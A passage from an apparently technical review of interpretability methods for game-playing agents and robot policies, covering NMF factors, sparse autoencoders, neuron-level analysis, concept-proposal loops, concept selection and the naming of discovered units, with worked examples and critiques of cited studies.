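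The ratings are an imperfect measure of interpretability. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the factors as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. Both also gave lower ratings to factors that relied on background objects, which should not matter in CoinRun. But an agent trained on 100 levels apparently used the background to track how much of the level was left. The factors helped reveal this shortcut, which a designer would want to know about, but the raters counted it against interpretability. Part of the rise in the table therefore reflects the agents' growing use of the objects people expected them to use.

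### From factors to actions

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses concepts found by NMF to explain how an agent chooses its moves, which a list of factors alone does not do. Bekkemoen and Langseth apply NMF to the activations of policies that play Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman, then train a simpler policy on the resulting concepts. For each prediction, the simpler policy selects one linear model from a set. Each model is a weighted sum of concepts in which most weights are zero, so a person can see which few concepts led to a particular move.

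Bekkemoen and Langseth report that the linear models perform well, rely on the same features as the original policy and reproduce its behaviour in critical states. A weighted sum can follow a quantity that changes gradually, such as the ball's position, which Pravetz's clusters did not preserve in Breakout. But as in Pravetz's work, the linear models are a second policy, so their agreement with the original matters more than their scores. If a factor were named wrongly, every model that uses it would be misleading.

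### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

McGrath and colleagues compressed 256 numbers into 36 factors. Activations might instead need to be expanded into a larger number of factors, because a network may represent more features than a layer has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. A layer with p neurons can have only p directions at right angles to each other, but when p is large it can have far more at nearly right angles. The slight overlaps between these directions cause little interference if only a few features are present at a time. Each neuron then takes part in many features, so a person who studies one neuron sees a confusing mixture of them.

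*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents SAEs as a way to separate this mixture. An SAE's dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, but the SAE uses only a few of them for any one activation. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) justifies this restriction on the grounds that a dataset may contain many concepts, but a single sentence or image usually contains few.

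The SAE is a separate small network, which researchers train on recorded activations after the agent has finished learning. In its simplest form, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation h into a code f with one number per dictionary entry. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as ĥ. The columns of W_d are the directions in the dictionary, and training adjusts all the weights W and constants b to minimise the average of

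‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of f, and a larger λ leaves fewer entries above zero. The second term uses the sum because this kind of training needs a quantity that changes gradually. The number of non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps.

Suppose that a Pong layer has two neurons and that an SAE has learned three directions, with all constants at zero. A person has already named them:

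| Unit | Direction | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | ball high |
| 2 | (0, 1) | ball approaching |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | enemy paddle still |

A new frame has the activation (3, 4). The code (3, 4, 0) reconstructs it as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and the code (0, 0, 5) reconstructs it as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both have zero reconstruction error, but the entries add up to 7 in the first code and 5 in the second, so the second has the lower loss. It describes the frame only as "enemy paddle still". If the ball was actually high and approaching, this description is wrong, and we cannot detect the mistake from the reconstruction error.

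The penalty also makes the amounts too small. With λ = 0.2, the third entry becomes 4.9 instead of 5, because 4.9 is the f that minimises (5 − f)² + 0.2f. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the K largest entries of the code and setting the others to zero. If the encoder takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each of the three directions, the entries are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With K = 1, only the 5 remains, and the decoder returns exactly (3, 4). *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies this variant to a robot policy, with 2,048 entries and K = 64.

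A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the entries mean anything. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 entries for Maia-2, a chess network trained on human games. To judge them, the researchers also measured how well the best single entry matched each of 93 labelled chess concepts. Choosing between dictionaries by a score like this favours the ones that contain concepts already on the researchers' list.

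### A game with two hidden rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an SAE on a task they understood completely. In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), an agent sorts nine objects into four numbered buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule. The researchers used two rules that assign each shape to different buckets. Triangles, for example, belong in bucket 3 under the first rule and bucket 2 under the second. A good strategy is to try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it, and the trained agent often did this.

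Their SAE includes an additional linear function G, which uses the code to predict ℓ, the scores that the policy gives to its possible actions. The loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁ + 0.1‖G(f) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms alone reward the dictionary for reconstructing the activation, whether or not the policy uses the information in that activation. The third term favours entries that help predict the agent's choice, much as the CoinRun researchers favoured factors that affected the agent's estimate.

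Tan and colleagues compared the dictionary entries with eight concepts they had chosen in advance, the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent could select. They defined the precision of entry j as

Prec(j) = P(concept present | fⱼ > 0)

An entry's precision for a concept is the share of decisions with the concept among those in which the entry is active. Recall is the share of decisions with the concept in which at least one entry with a precision of 0.8 or more for it is active. Average recall was 0.785 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets.

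The groups were much less precise than their members. When at least one entry in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average. The figure for shapes was 72.2%. For example, suppose ten entries are all active on the same 40 decisions with the concept, and each is also active on 10 decisions of its own without the concept. Each entry has a precision of 40/50, or 0.8, but together they are active on 140 decisions, so the group's precision is 40/140, or 0.29. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can hide this kind of redundancy.

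The perfect recall for buckets is also less surprising given that the chosen bucket is part of the network's move. The researchers recorded the activations where the network produces its move and trained the dictionary to predict the scores behind that move.

Some entries seemed to reflect the agent's strategy, which was not one of the eight concepts. One was active at the beginning of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. Only one of the rules allows this move, and it succeeded about half the time, so the entry seems to correspond to trying out a rule. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which is correct only under the other rule. These moves consistently succeeded, which suggests that the agent made them after finding out which rule applied. These entries are more interesting than entries for shapes, but the researchers had designed the task to produce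 this strategy and were looking for it. They also did not change any entries while the agent played, so they cannot say whether these entries cause the agent to switch rules.

### Better and worse lines of chess

In chess, nobody can write down the full explanation of a good plan in advance. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features that separate good plans from bad ones in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. For a given starting position, Poupart took one later position from the best line of play and another from a worse line. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) received the network's activation for each later position, joined to the activation for the starting position.

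Poupart divided the code into common entries c, intended for what the two lines share, and differentiating entries d. With + for the better line and − for the worse, the additional loss is the average of

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term is small when the common entries are the same for both lines, and the second is small when no differentiating entry is active in both. Training also required a linear classifier to identify which line a position came from, using the differentiating entries.

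The two groups of entries hardly differed. Poupart tested how well a classifier could use each group to recognise the better line, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common. The differentiating entries scored 0.566 and the common ones 0.537. Poupart writes that the common entries did better, but the results table shows the opposite. Some common entries also seemed to reflect memorised lines of play, and 153 of them were active less than 0.1% of the time.

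Poupart illustrates the dictionary with one entry related to protecting the king and another related to threats by rooks, and says that these examples are cherry-picked. They show that a few readable entries exist, but not how common they are. *Chessformer* (2026) instead shows the first 20 units from each layer of the chess network Maia-3, out of 8,192 in total. The order is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample, and interpretable units were common in it. The units come from a transcoder, which is related to the SAE but learns to predict the output of the network's layers instead of reconstructing their input.

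### Single neurons as units

Researchers need a dictionary only if the neurons are hard to interpret. In CoinRun, each NMF factor put nearly all its weight on a single channel, which is one neuron's calculation repeated across the screen, so NMF mostly picked out the most relevant of the layer's 32 channels. Using neurons as units avoids training a second network and choosing a dictionary size, but the neurons still need to be named. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, matches neurons to combinations of concepts that the researchers define beforehand, which brings back the circularity.

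Some Pong agents depend on very few neurons. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave a network's image-processing layers random weights and trained only the later layers. In a version of Pong without added randomness, the agents used between one and three of the 64 neurons in the first trained layer. Three agents trained in a version that randomly repeats the previous button press used 5, 7 and 11 neurons and scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, respectively. When Norton set those neurons to zero, all three scored −21.

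This kind of agent is unusual, because the image layers are normally trained too. When Norton trained them, Pong agents used 58 to 64 of the 64 neurons. Even when an agent depends on few neurons, each one may still be hard to interpret. Norton estimates that about five quantities describe the state of a Pong game, including the positions of the ball and paddles. An agent with three active neurons must either ignore some of those quantities or combine several in one neuron. Ignoring them is possible in the version of Pong without randomness, which Danesh and colleagues' machines could play without using the screen.

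The broader case for treating neurons as the basic parts comes from image classifiers and language models, not game-playing agents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, a car feature in an image classifier seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

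A smaller network does not necessarily squeeze more unrelated meanings into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. This could matter for game-playing networks, which are much smaller than language models, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for agents trained by reward.

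*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons in language models add to the output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same approach could help explain neurons that look like mixtures in game-playing agents. For example, a Pong neuron that responds to both a high ball and a low paddle may be adding to the score for "up" in both situations.

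Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model to zero and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using the same limit on 23 language models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token (roughly a word). The layers that researchers study in Atari agents often have only 64 to 512 neurons, so neuron-based explanations of these agents could be far shorter.

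NMF factors, dictionary entries and neurons all describe an activation as a sum of parts, but the network may not use the activation that way. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task when added to its activations. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

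## Having people or language models propose concepts in a loop

A researcher can show an agent's behaviour or activations to a person or a language model and ask which concepts might explain them. The researcher then tests the proposed concepts, collects the cases they fail to explain, and asks again. These concepts are already in words, whereas clusters, factors and dictionary entries have to be named afterwards, and those names can be wrong.

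*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) uses such a loop to have language models find the hidden rule behind a few examples. In each round the model proposes several rules, and a program scores every rule h:

s(h) = (examples on which h gives the right output) ÷ (all examples)

The program sends the best rule's mistakes back to the model, which proposes new rules, and the loop ends when a rule fits every example. Without this feedback, the loop would be another way to list concepts in advance. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) describes a similar loop for image classification, in which a language model keeps generating concepts for each class of image and the concepts are scored by classification error. For a game-playing agent, the examples would be recorded situations and the correct output would be the move the agent made.

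### Labelling or combining concepts instead of proposing them

Some methods reduce the work of building a vocabulary without asking anyone for a new concept. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) train concept bottlenecks with concepts the designers have already chosen, such as seven for Pong, but they start without labels for the value of each concept in each frame. They train several copies of the network that predicts the concepts and request labels for the frames on which the copies disagree most. The agent then learns to act on the predicted concepts. As it improves, it reaches new situations, which provide new frames to label.

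These agents earned nearly the maximum reward in all five games with 300 to 5,000 labels per game, while an earlier method needed between 1 and 15 million. Ye and colleagues also replaced the human labeller with GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. The agents then reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds but less than 25% in CartPole, Boxing and Pong. GPT-4o got 87% of the Pong labels wrong, but it dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models. Even with better labels, the method would not find concepts missing from the list, because disagreement between the copies only shows where a listed concept is hard to recognise.

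In *EXPIL*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024) have a program build new concepts from a trained agent's play. Logicians call a yes-or-no property of objects a predicate, and the creation of new ones predicate invention. The program starts with the positions of the objects, a check for whether an object is absent, and two functions, distance and direction. It cuts the range of each function into small intervals, so one candidate might be "the enemy is 4% to 5% of the maximum distance away". It then compares the candidates with 800 recorded situations for each action, using two measures:

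necessity = share of situations with the action in which the predicate is true

sufficiency = share of situations with other actions in which the predicate is false

A predicate that covers every possible distance is always true, so its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0. A very narrow interval usually has high sufficiency but low necessity. The program therefore merges neighbouring intervals and then removes the least helpful ones until sufficiency is high enough. In Getout, where the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy, one resulting predicate is true when the enemy is 4% to 8% of the maximum distance away. Sha and colleagues interpret this as a safe distance for jumping.

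Rules built from such predicates scored 13.7 in Getout, against 13.5 for people and 3.8 for a PPO agent. In Loot, a game of keys and locks, they scored 4.3, slightly below the PPO agent's 4.5 and well below people's 5.7. An earlier rule-learning method without game-specific concepts did worse than random play in both games, so the invented predicates helped. No designer chose the 4% to 8% interval, but the program could never invent a predicate about speed, because neither of its functions compares two moments. SCoBots has the same kind of limit, though it has more functions.

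### Players who supply the vocabulary

People other than the designers may think of different concepts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built a system that answers questions such as "why not just walk left here?" in the user's own terms. If the suggested action fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must be true for the action to work. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the missing precondition might be that there is no skull on the left.

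The search begins with every listed concept that is false in the situation where the action failed. It then samples similar situations. Whenever the action works in one of them, the search discards the candidates that are false there, since the action evidently does not need them. If a candidate survives, it becomes the explanation. If none does, the program reports that the concept list is incomplete. (The version used in the experiments works with probabilities, because the networks that recognise the concepts make occasional mistakes.)

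Sreedharan and colleagues wrote ten concepts themselves for each of two screens of Montezuma's Revenge. For two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they asked graduate students unfamiliar with the research to play the game in a browser and describe the concepts they considered relevant to particular actions. Six students produced 25 different concepts for a variant with a switch, and seven produced 38 for a variant that penalises pushing from certain cells more heavily. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, based on how often they occurred in the game, and trained a network to recognise each one.

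The search found the right concept every time, but the switch and the expensive cells were brightly coloured squares that players could hardly miss. The right concept was also always on the list, so these experiments did not test how reliably the program detects an incomplete list.

The explanations helped people. Of 20 participants, 19 preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. In another test, participants had to solve the switch puzzle and saw an explanation whenever they made an invalid move. The 23 who received concept explanations took 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who received importance maps. But these explanations describe the rules of the game, not the reasons for a policy's choices. Learning that the switch must be on tells a player how to solve the puzzle, whatever the agent's network computes. An explanation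 of this kind would not reveal that a Pong agent follows the enemy's paddle.

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, by Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), lets a user add a concept while the system is in use. They test this in a simplified Minecraft world where the agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can build one from a plank or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system's vocabulary has no concept for this.

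The user tells the system how the new concept relates to a known one, such as that the agent must be in the storage area before it can pick up the broken ladder. The agent moves at random until it picks up the ladder, and the system infers, without asking the user, that the agent was in the storage area just before. The system then asks the user to label situations a few steps away from that one, which are probably further examples, and random situations, which are probably counterexamples. After enough answers, the system trains a network to recognise the concept and penalises the agent for entering the storage area.

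Learning the concept took 303 answers when the nearest known concept was one step away. At two and three steps, it took 381 and 382 answers, plus a few boxes drawn around the relevant part of the screen. On all ten maps, the new agent delivered the ladder without entering the storage area, whereas an ordinary agent always entered it. The "user" answering the questions was a program that never made a mistake, so people may need more questions. The program also knew from the beginning which concept was missing, and working that out is the hard part of explaining an unfamiliar policy.

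### Asking a language model about failures

Language models can propose concepts on demand, and robotics researchers have automated the requests for them. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot ready-made skills, such as stacking or pouring, but no concepts. The robot tries its skills and records which attempts succeed. The system requests a new concept only when the existing concepts do not distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one.

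Suppose a robot poured tea successfully once and failed once, and every listed concept had the same value before both attempts. The system shows the pair to a model that accepts images and asks for a property that distinguishes them. The model might propose "the robot is holding the teapot". It then judges from images whether this was true before each recorded attempt, and the system keeps the concept only if it helps to predict success and failure across all the attempts. A property that fits the original pair only by chance usually fails this test.

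The same model proposes the concept and judges when it holds, so a misunderstanding can affect both steps. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) warns that such judgements often get worse in specialised settings, which differ from the internet data used to train these models. Its method lets the language model propose concepts, but uses the changes caused by a robot's actions to train separate networks to recognise those concepts.

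The wording of the request also affects which concepts the model proposes. *VisualPredicator* (2024) alternates between asking how situations where an action works differ from those where it doesn't, and asking what a successful action changed. The second question is usually easier for the model. *ExoPredicator* (2025) asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for a small set of the "most essential" concepts and forbids any that concern only an object's position and orientation. These instructions keep the list short, but they also mean that the designer decides what may count as an explanation.

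Other systems ask a model for concepts only once and give it no feedback on mistakes. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model receives a description of a game and some example images, then names the features a player would need. For the Atari game Skiing, it listed the next gate, the closest tree, and the skier's position and sideways speed. A new decision-tree policy trained on those features performed as well as policies that read the images directly. *CDE*, by Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), gave GPT-4 only the task instruction. For "Open the microwave door", GPT-4 returned "microwave door handle", and the robot received extra reward for exploring around that object.

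Such lists are useful for training, but the language model writes them before there is an agent to explain, so they describe how the task ought to work. If an existing robot had learned to find the microwave by the clock next to it, the model would have had no reason to list "clock" based on the instruction. Language models can also label units that another method has already discovered, as in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), but then the candidate concepts come from the activations.

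### Choosing from a bank with Decision-Relevant Selection

A proposer can easily produce hundreds of candidate concepts, far too many for a readable explanation. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents a method for shortening the list, called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). DRS starts with K yes-or-no concepts, which may come from people or a language model, and picks k of them. A good selection distinguishes situations in which the same action has different consequences.

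The method measures consequences with Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. A reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ times its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The Q-distance between two situations is their largest difference for any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Let g(s) be the code of a situation, meaning the list of values that the chosen concepts have in it. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between two situations with the same code. If V\*(s) is the expected reward of the best possible policy and V_g(s) that of the best policy that sees only the code, then

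V\*(s) − V_g(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step in states 1 and 3 and no reward in states 2 and 4. It can step left, step right or stay, and its designer may give it one of two concepts, "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3".

With the first concept, the agent can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones, which is the best possible policy. With the second, it can recognise state 3 but has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. It does best by moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, so it leaves state 1 even though staying would be better. The paper gives average rewards of 9.5 for the first concept and 9.1 for the second, which follow if γ is 0.9 and every starting state is equally likely.

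States 1 and 3 have identical Q-values, as do states 2 and 4, so "even" has an abstraction error of 0. Under "divisible by 3", states 1 and 2 share a code, but staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the error is 1.9. The error therefore ranks the two concepts correctly, but the bound on the loss is much less informative. The bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, while no policy in this game can earn more than 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9.

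Finding the best k concepts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. DRS uses a standard optimisation program to minimise the total Q-distance between situations that share a code. The program must also give different codes to at least 75% of the pairs of situations in which the original policy acts differently. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version, without the 75% rule, achieves the lowest possible abstraction error. In the experiments they dropped one of its constraints because it hurt performance, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

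The experiments compared DRS, which picked a quarter of each bank, with random choice and two simpler selection rules. With error-free concept values, policies trained on the concepts DRS chose earned 159% more reward than the best alternative in CartPole, 44% more in a simulation of blood sugar control, 28% more in a grid world and 5% more in Boxing. DRS did poorly in Pong. When a neural network had to predict the concept values, with some errors, DRS did best or nearly best in all four games tested, including Pong. In the grid world, it chose on average three of the four concepts about the direction the agent was facing, which the two simpler rules missed.

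Another test used a standard set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, from which earlier researchers had selected 112 by hand. DRS picked the same 112. But the simple rule of preferring attributes that vary a lot between photographs also picked them, so this result is weak evidence for choosing by consequences.

The Pong bank contains 228 concepts about the positions and speeds of the ball and both paddles. Raman and colleagues describe the concepts DRS selected for the grid world but not those for Pong, so it is unclear whether DRS relied on concepts about the enemy's paddle. It could not have selected the score, because DRS can only choose concepts already in the bank and the score isn't one of them.

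### Two situations with the same code and different actions

Researchers can also use the idea behind abstraction error to test for a missing concept. If a policy π depends on a situation s only through its code g(s), then π(s) = f(g(s)) for some function f, so any two situations with the same code must lead to the same action. If a researcher finds two situations with the same code that lead to different actions, the vocabulary lacks something the policy responds to.

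In the following example, the vocabulary has two concepts and leaves out the enemy's paddle:

| Frame | Ball above agent's paddle | Ball approaching | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | up |
| 2 | no | yes | down |
| 3 | yes | no | up |
| 4 | yes | yes | down |

Frames 1 and 4 have the same code, but the agent moves up in one and down in the other, so an explanation that uses only these two concepts can match at most three of the four actions. The agent moves towards the height of the enemy's paddle, which is on the same side of the agent's paddle as the ball in the first three frames. Frame 4 comes from a game with a lazy enemy, which returned the ball from a low position and stayed there while the ball rose. A third concept, "enemy's paddle above agent's paddle", has the values yes, no, yes and no in the four frames, and it predicts all four actions by itself.

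The conflict proves that a concept is missing but not which one. Any property that differs between frames 1 and 4 would remove the conflict, including "the agent is ahead" if the score happened to differ. An irrelevant concept that is true in a random half of all frames has a one in two chance of separating a single pair. With ten independent pairs, the chance that it is always true for one action and always false for the other is 2 × (1/4)¹⁰, or about two in a million. More conflicts therefore rule out coincidences, but not concepts that correlate with the correct one. If every "down" frame came from a game with a lazy enemy, "enemy's paddle is still" would pass this test as easily as the correct concept.

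The proof also requires accurate concept values. If the policy chooses at random between actions, the researcher has to compare its action probabilities instead of single moves. A policy that receives several frames at once may respond to information from earlier frames, such as the ball's speed. The missing concept may also be only a finer version of a listed one. For example, "ball above paddle" has the same value whether the ball is one pixel higher or fifty, but an agent may well treat those cases differently.

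A lack of conflicts proves little, because the recordings may not contain the situations that would produce them. In ordinary Pong, where the enemy's paddle follows the ball, cases like frame 4 are rare and easy to mistake for noise.

DRS doesn't use this signal. Before selecting concepts, it merges all situations that have the same code under the full bank, which removes the pairs that could reveal a gap. Checking those pairs first would take little extra work. In Raman and colleagues' Pong recordings, 200,000 steps produced only 1,951 different codes, or about 100 steps per code, so there should be plenty of pairs to compare. The full bank's abstraction error would also be worth reporting, because every smaller selection merges at least the same situations and so can't have a lower error.

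Comparing actions, however, is better than comparing Q-values for explaining an existing policy. An agent may have a habit that neither helps nor harms it, such as moving differently when it is ahead. Such a habit would change the agent's actions but barely change its Q-values.

### Readable candidates and human expectations

The main advantage of proposed concepts is that people can read them from the start. Language can also express far more concepts than a fixed set of functions can. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) tested a learning program with 28 built-in operations on two new concepts that people learned quickly and could put into words. The program could learn neither, because its designers had not anticipated them and no combination of the operations could express them. EXPIL would have the same trouble with "the agent is ahead by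 two points", which a person or a language model can write down.

In this approach, a person or language model has to think of each concept. Players suggest what they notice on the screen, and language models suggest what people have written about similar tasks. Both would probably name the enemy's paddle in Pong, since it is one of three moving objects, but they would be unlikely to name the emulator bug that Zahavy and colleagues found among a Breakout agent's clusters. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce their confirmation bias, so their system attaches a probability to each explanation.

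Testing the proposed concepts only partly helps. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a formal check can show that a new predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to anything real. Similarly, a concept can match a policy's recorded moves, as the ball does in ordinary Pong, but the match doesn't show that the policy uses that concept.

The loop leads beyond what its proposer expected mainly when the proposed concepts fail to explain the agent's behavior, and the agent's activations can then help find what is missing. If a policy acts differently in frames 1 and 4, the activations in its last hidden layer must differ too, even if no one can say why. A researcher can look for clusters or dictionary entries that change between the two frames and use them as candidates for the missing concept. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly suggest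 that automatic methods for finding concepts could take over when their system reports that its list is incomplete.

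## Naming a discovered unit and testing whether the agent uses it

Suppose a researcher has found a dictionary entry that changes between two frames that have the same description in the concept vocabulary. The researcher still has to name the entry and find out whether the agent uses it. Showing that the name is accurate does not show that the entry affects what the agent does, or vice versa.

Much of the recent work on both problems uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. OpenVLA outputs each movement as a short series of tokens from a fixed set, the way a language model outputs text. Another VLA, π0.5, has a backbone that processes images and text and a smaller network, the action expert, that outputs movements as continuous numbers. Researchers often test both models in LIBERO, a collection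 of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

### What the strongest examples leave out

A person usually names a unit after looking at the frames in which it is most active. This takes time for every unit, and some units have no obvious name. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) inspected 45 dictionary entries from each of seven robot policies. They marked 14 entries from π0 and 13 from π0.5 as "uncertain" because these entries were active but had no reliable interpretation. They were only sorting entries into broad types, such as those that react to the current stage of a task, which is easier than naming each one exactly.

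Even a convincing name may be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets, using six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. In the table, precision is again the share of active cases that show the concept, and recall is the share of cases showing the concept in which this one neuron is active. The paper uses these two terms the other way round. Overlap is the number of cases with both the concept and an active neuron, divided by the number with either.

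| Proposed name | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A person who sees only the cases where a unit is active can judge its precision but not its recall, so for a unit that responds to pets, the label "animal" looks as good as "pet". Similarly, if a Pong unit is active only when the ball is high and approaching, "ball high" fits all the frames that activate it most, even though the unit is inactive whenever a high ball moves away.

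Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring how well a name fits a unit. They made the concept labels too narrow, for instance by randomly deleting half of them, or too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the methods passed, including overlap and correlation.

### Captions and logical formulas

A language model that accepts images can name a unit in place of a person. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, showed short image sequences from different runs of the same robot task to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked it for one phrase describing the shared event and one of six stages, such as "contact" or "detach", and told it to ignore small differences between runs. But a robot policy might depend on one of those differences, such as a shadow beside the bowl, and the description would then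 leave it out.

These captions describe groups of similar moments, not dictionary entries. An entry that becomes active when the robot releases a bowl could be responding to the open gripper, the bowl's position or the end of the task. Jin and colleagues therefore used the captions only to help people inspect the results, and say the meaning of individual entries remains unclear.

Logical formulas make the proposed name exact. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies them to the card game Blackjack and to LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The researchers cut each variable of the game into ranges or single values, which gave them simple concepts such as "the player's cards add up to 17". A program then joined these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to match each neuron. If A is the set of recorded states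 in which the neuron's output is above zero and C is the set in which the formula is true, the score is

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

This is the same overlap as in the pets example. There were too many formulas to try, so the program kept the ten best at each length and extended those, up to a length of five.

One LunarLander neuron matched "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground". A Blackjack neuron matched "the player has 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92. Each unit of its activity raises the value of stopping by 0.371 and the value of drawing a card by 0.157, so it favours stopping on a strong hand. Other formulas are less informative. One neuron matched "the player does not have 9, 10 or 11" with a score of 0.89, but that is true of most hands, so any neuron active for most hands would score well, whatever it responded to. Another formula combined conditions on the spacecraft's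 position, tilt and sideways speed that no short phrase would cover.

The researchers checked the names by changing the state of the game. When they changed the player's total from 20 to 14, the activation of the neuron for strong hands fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent drew a card instead of stopping. This supports the name, but it doesn't show that the neuron caused the change in action, because every other neuron also received the new hand. Setting the neuron to zero while the player still had 20 would have tested its role directly.

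Hand-made concepts do little harm in Blackjack, because the agent sees only three variables and the concepts cover every value of each. In LunarLander, a neuron that responded to falling too fast for the current height would be hard to describe with five range conditions.

### MIND's fixed list of concepts

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present MIND, a method that gives dictionary entries names from a fixed list and then uses the entries to detect a robot's failures. For OpenVLA, they trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer near the middle of the network, with a separate activation for each image patch, word and part of the movement. Its dictionary has 16,384 entries, with about 40 to 50 active at a time. They trained the autoencoder without information about concepts, tasks or whether the robot succeeded.

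The researchers fixed the list of possible names before examining any activations. The list contains state concepts, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with these concepts, so nobody has to look at examples.

An entry counts as firing when its value exceeds a threshold of 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the highest value it reached in training. The program calculates precision and recall for every combination of concept and threshold, and keeps those where the entry fires at least 50 times, with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. It names the entry after the concept in the remaining combination with the highest recall. If no combination qualifies, the entry has no name.

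Suppose there are 1,000 frames and an entry fires in 60 of them at the 20% threshold:

| Concept | Frames with the concept | Entry also fires | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 100 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.57 | Chosen |
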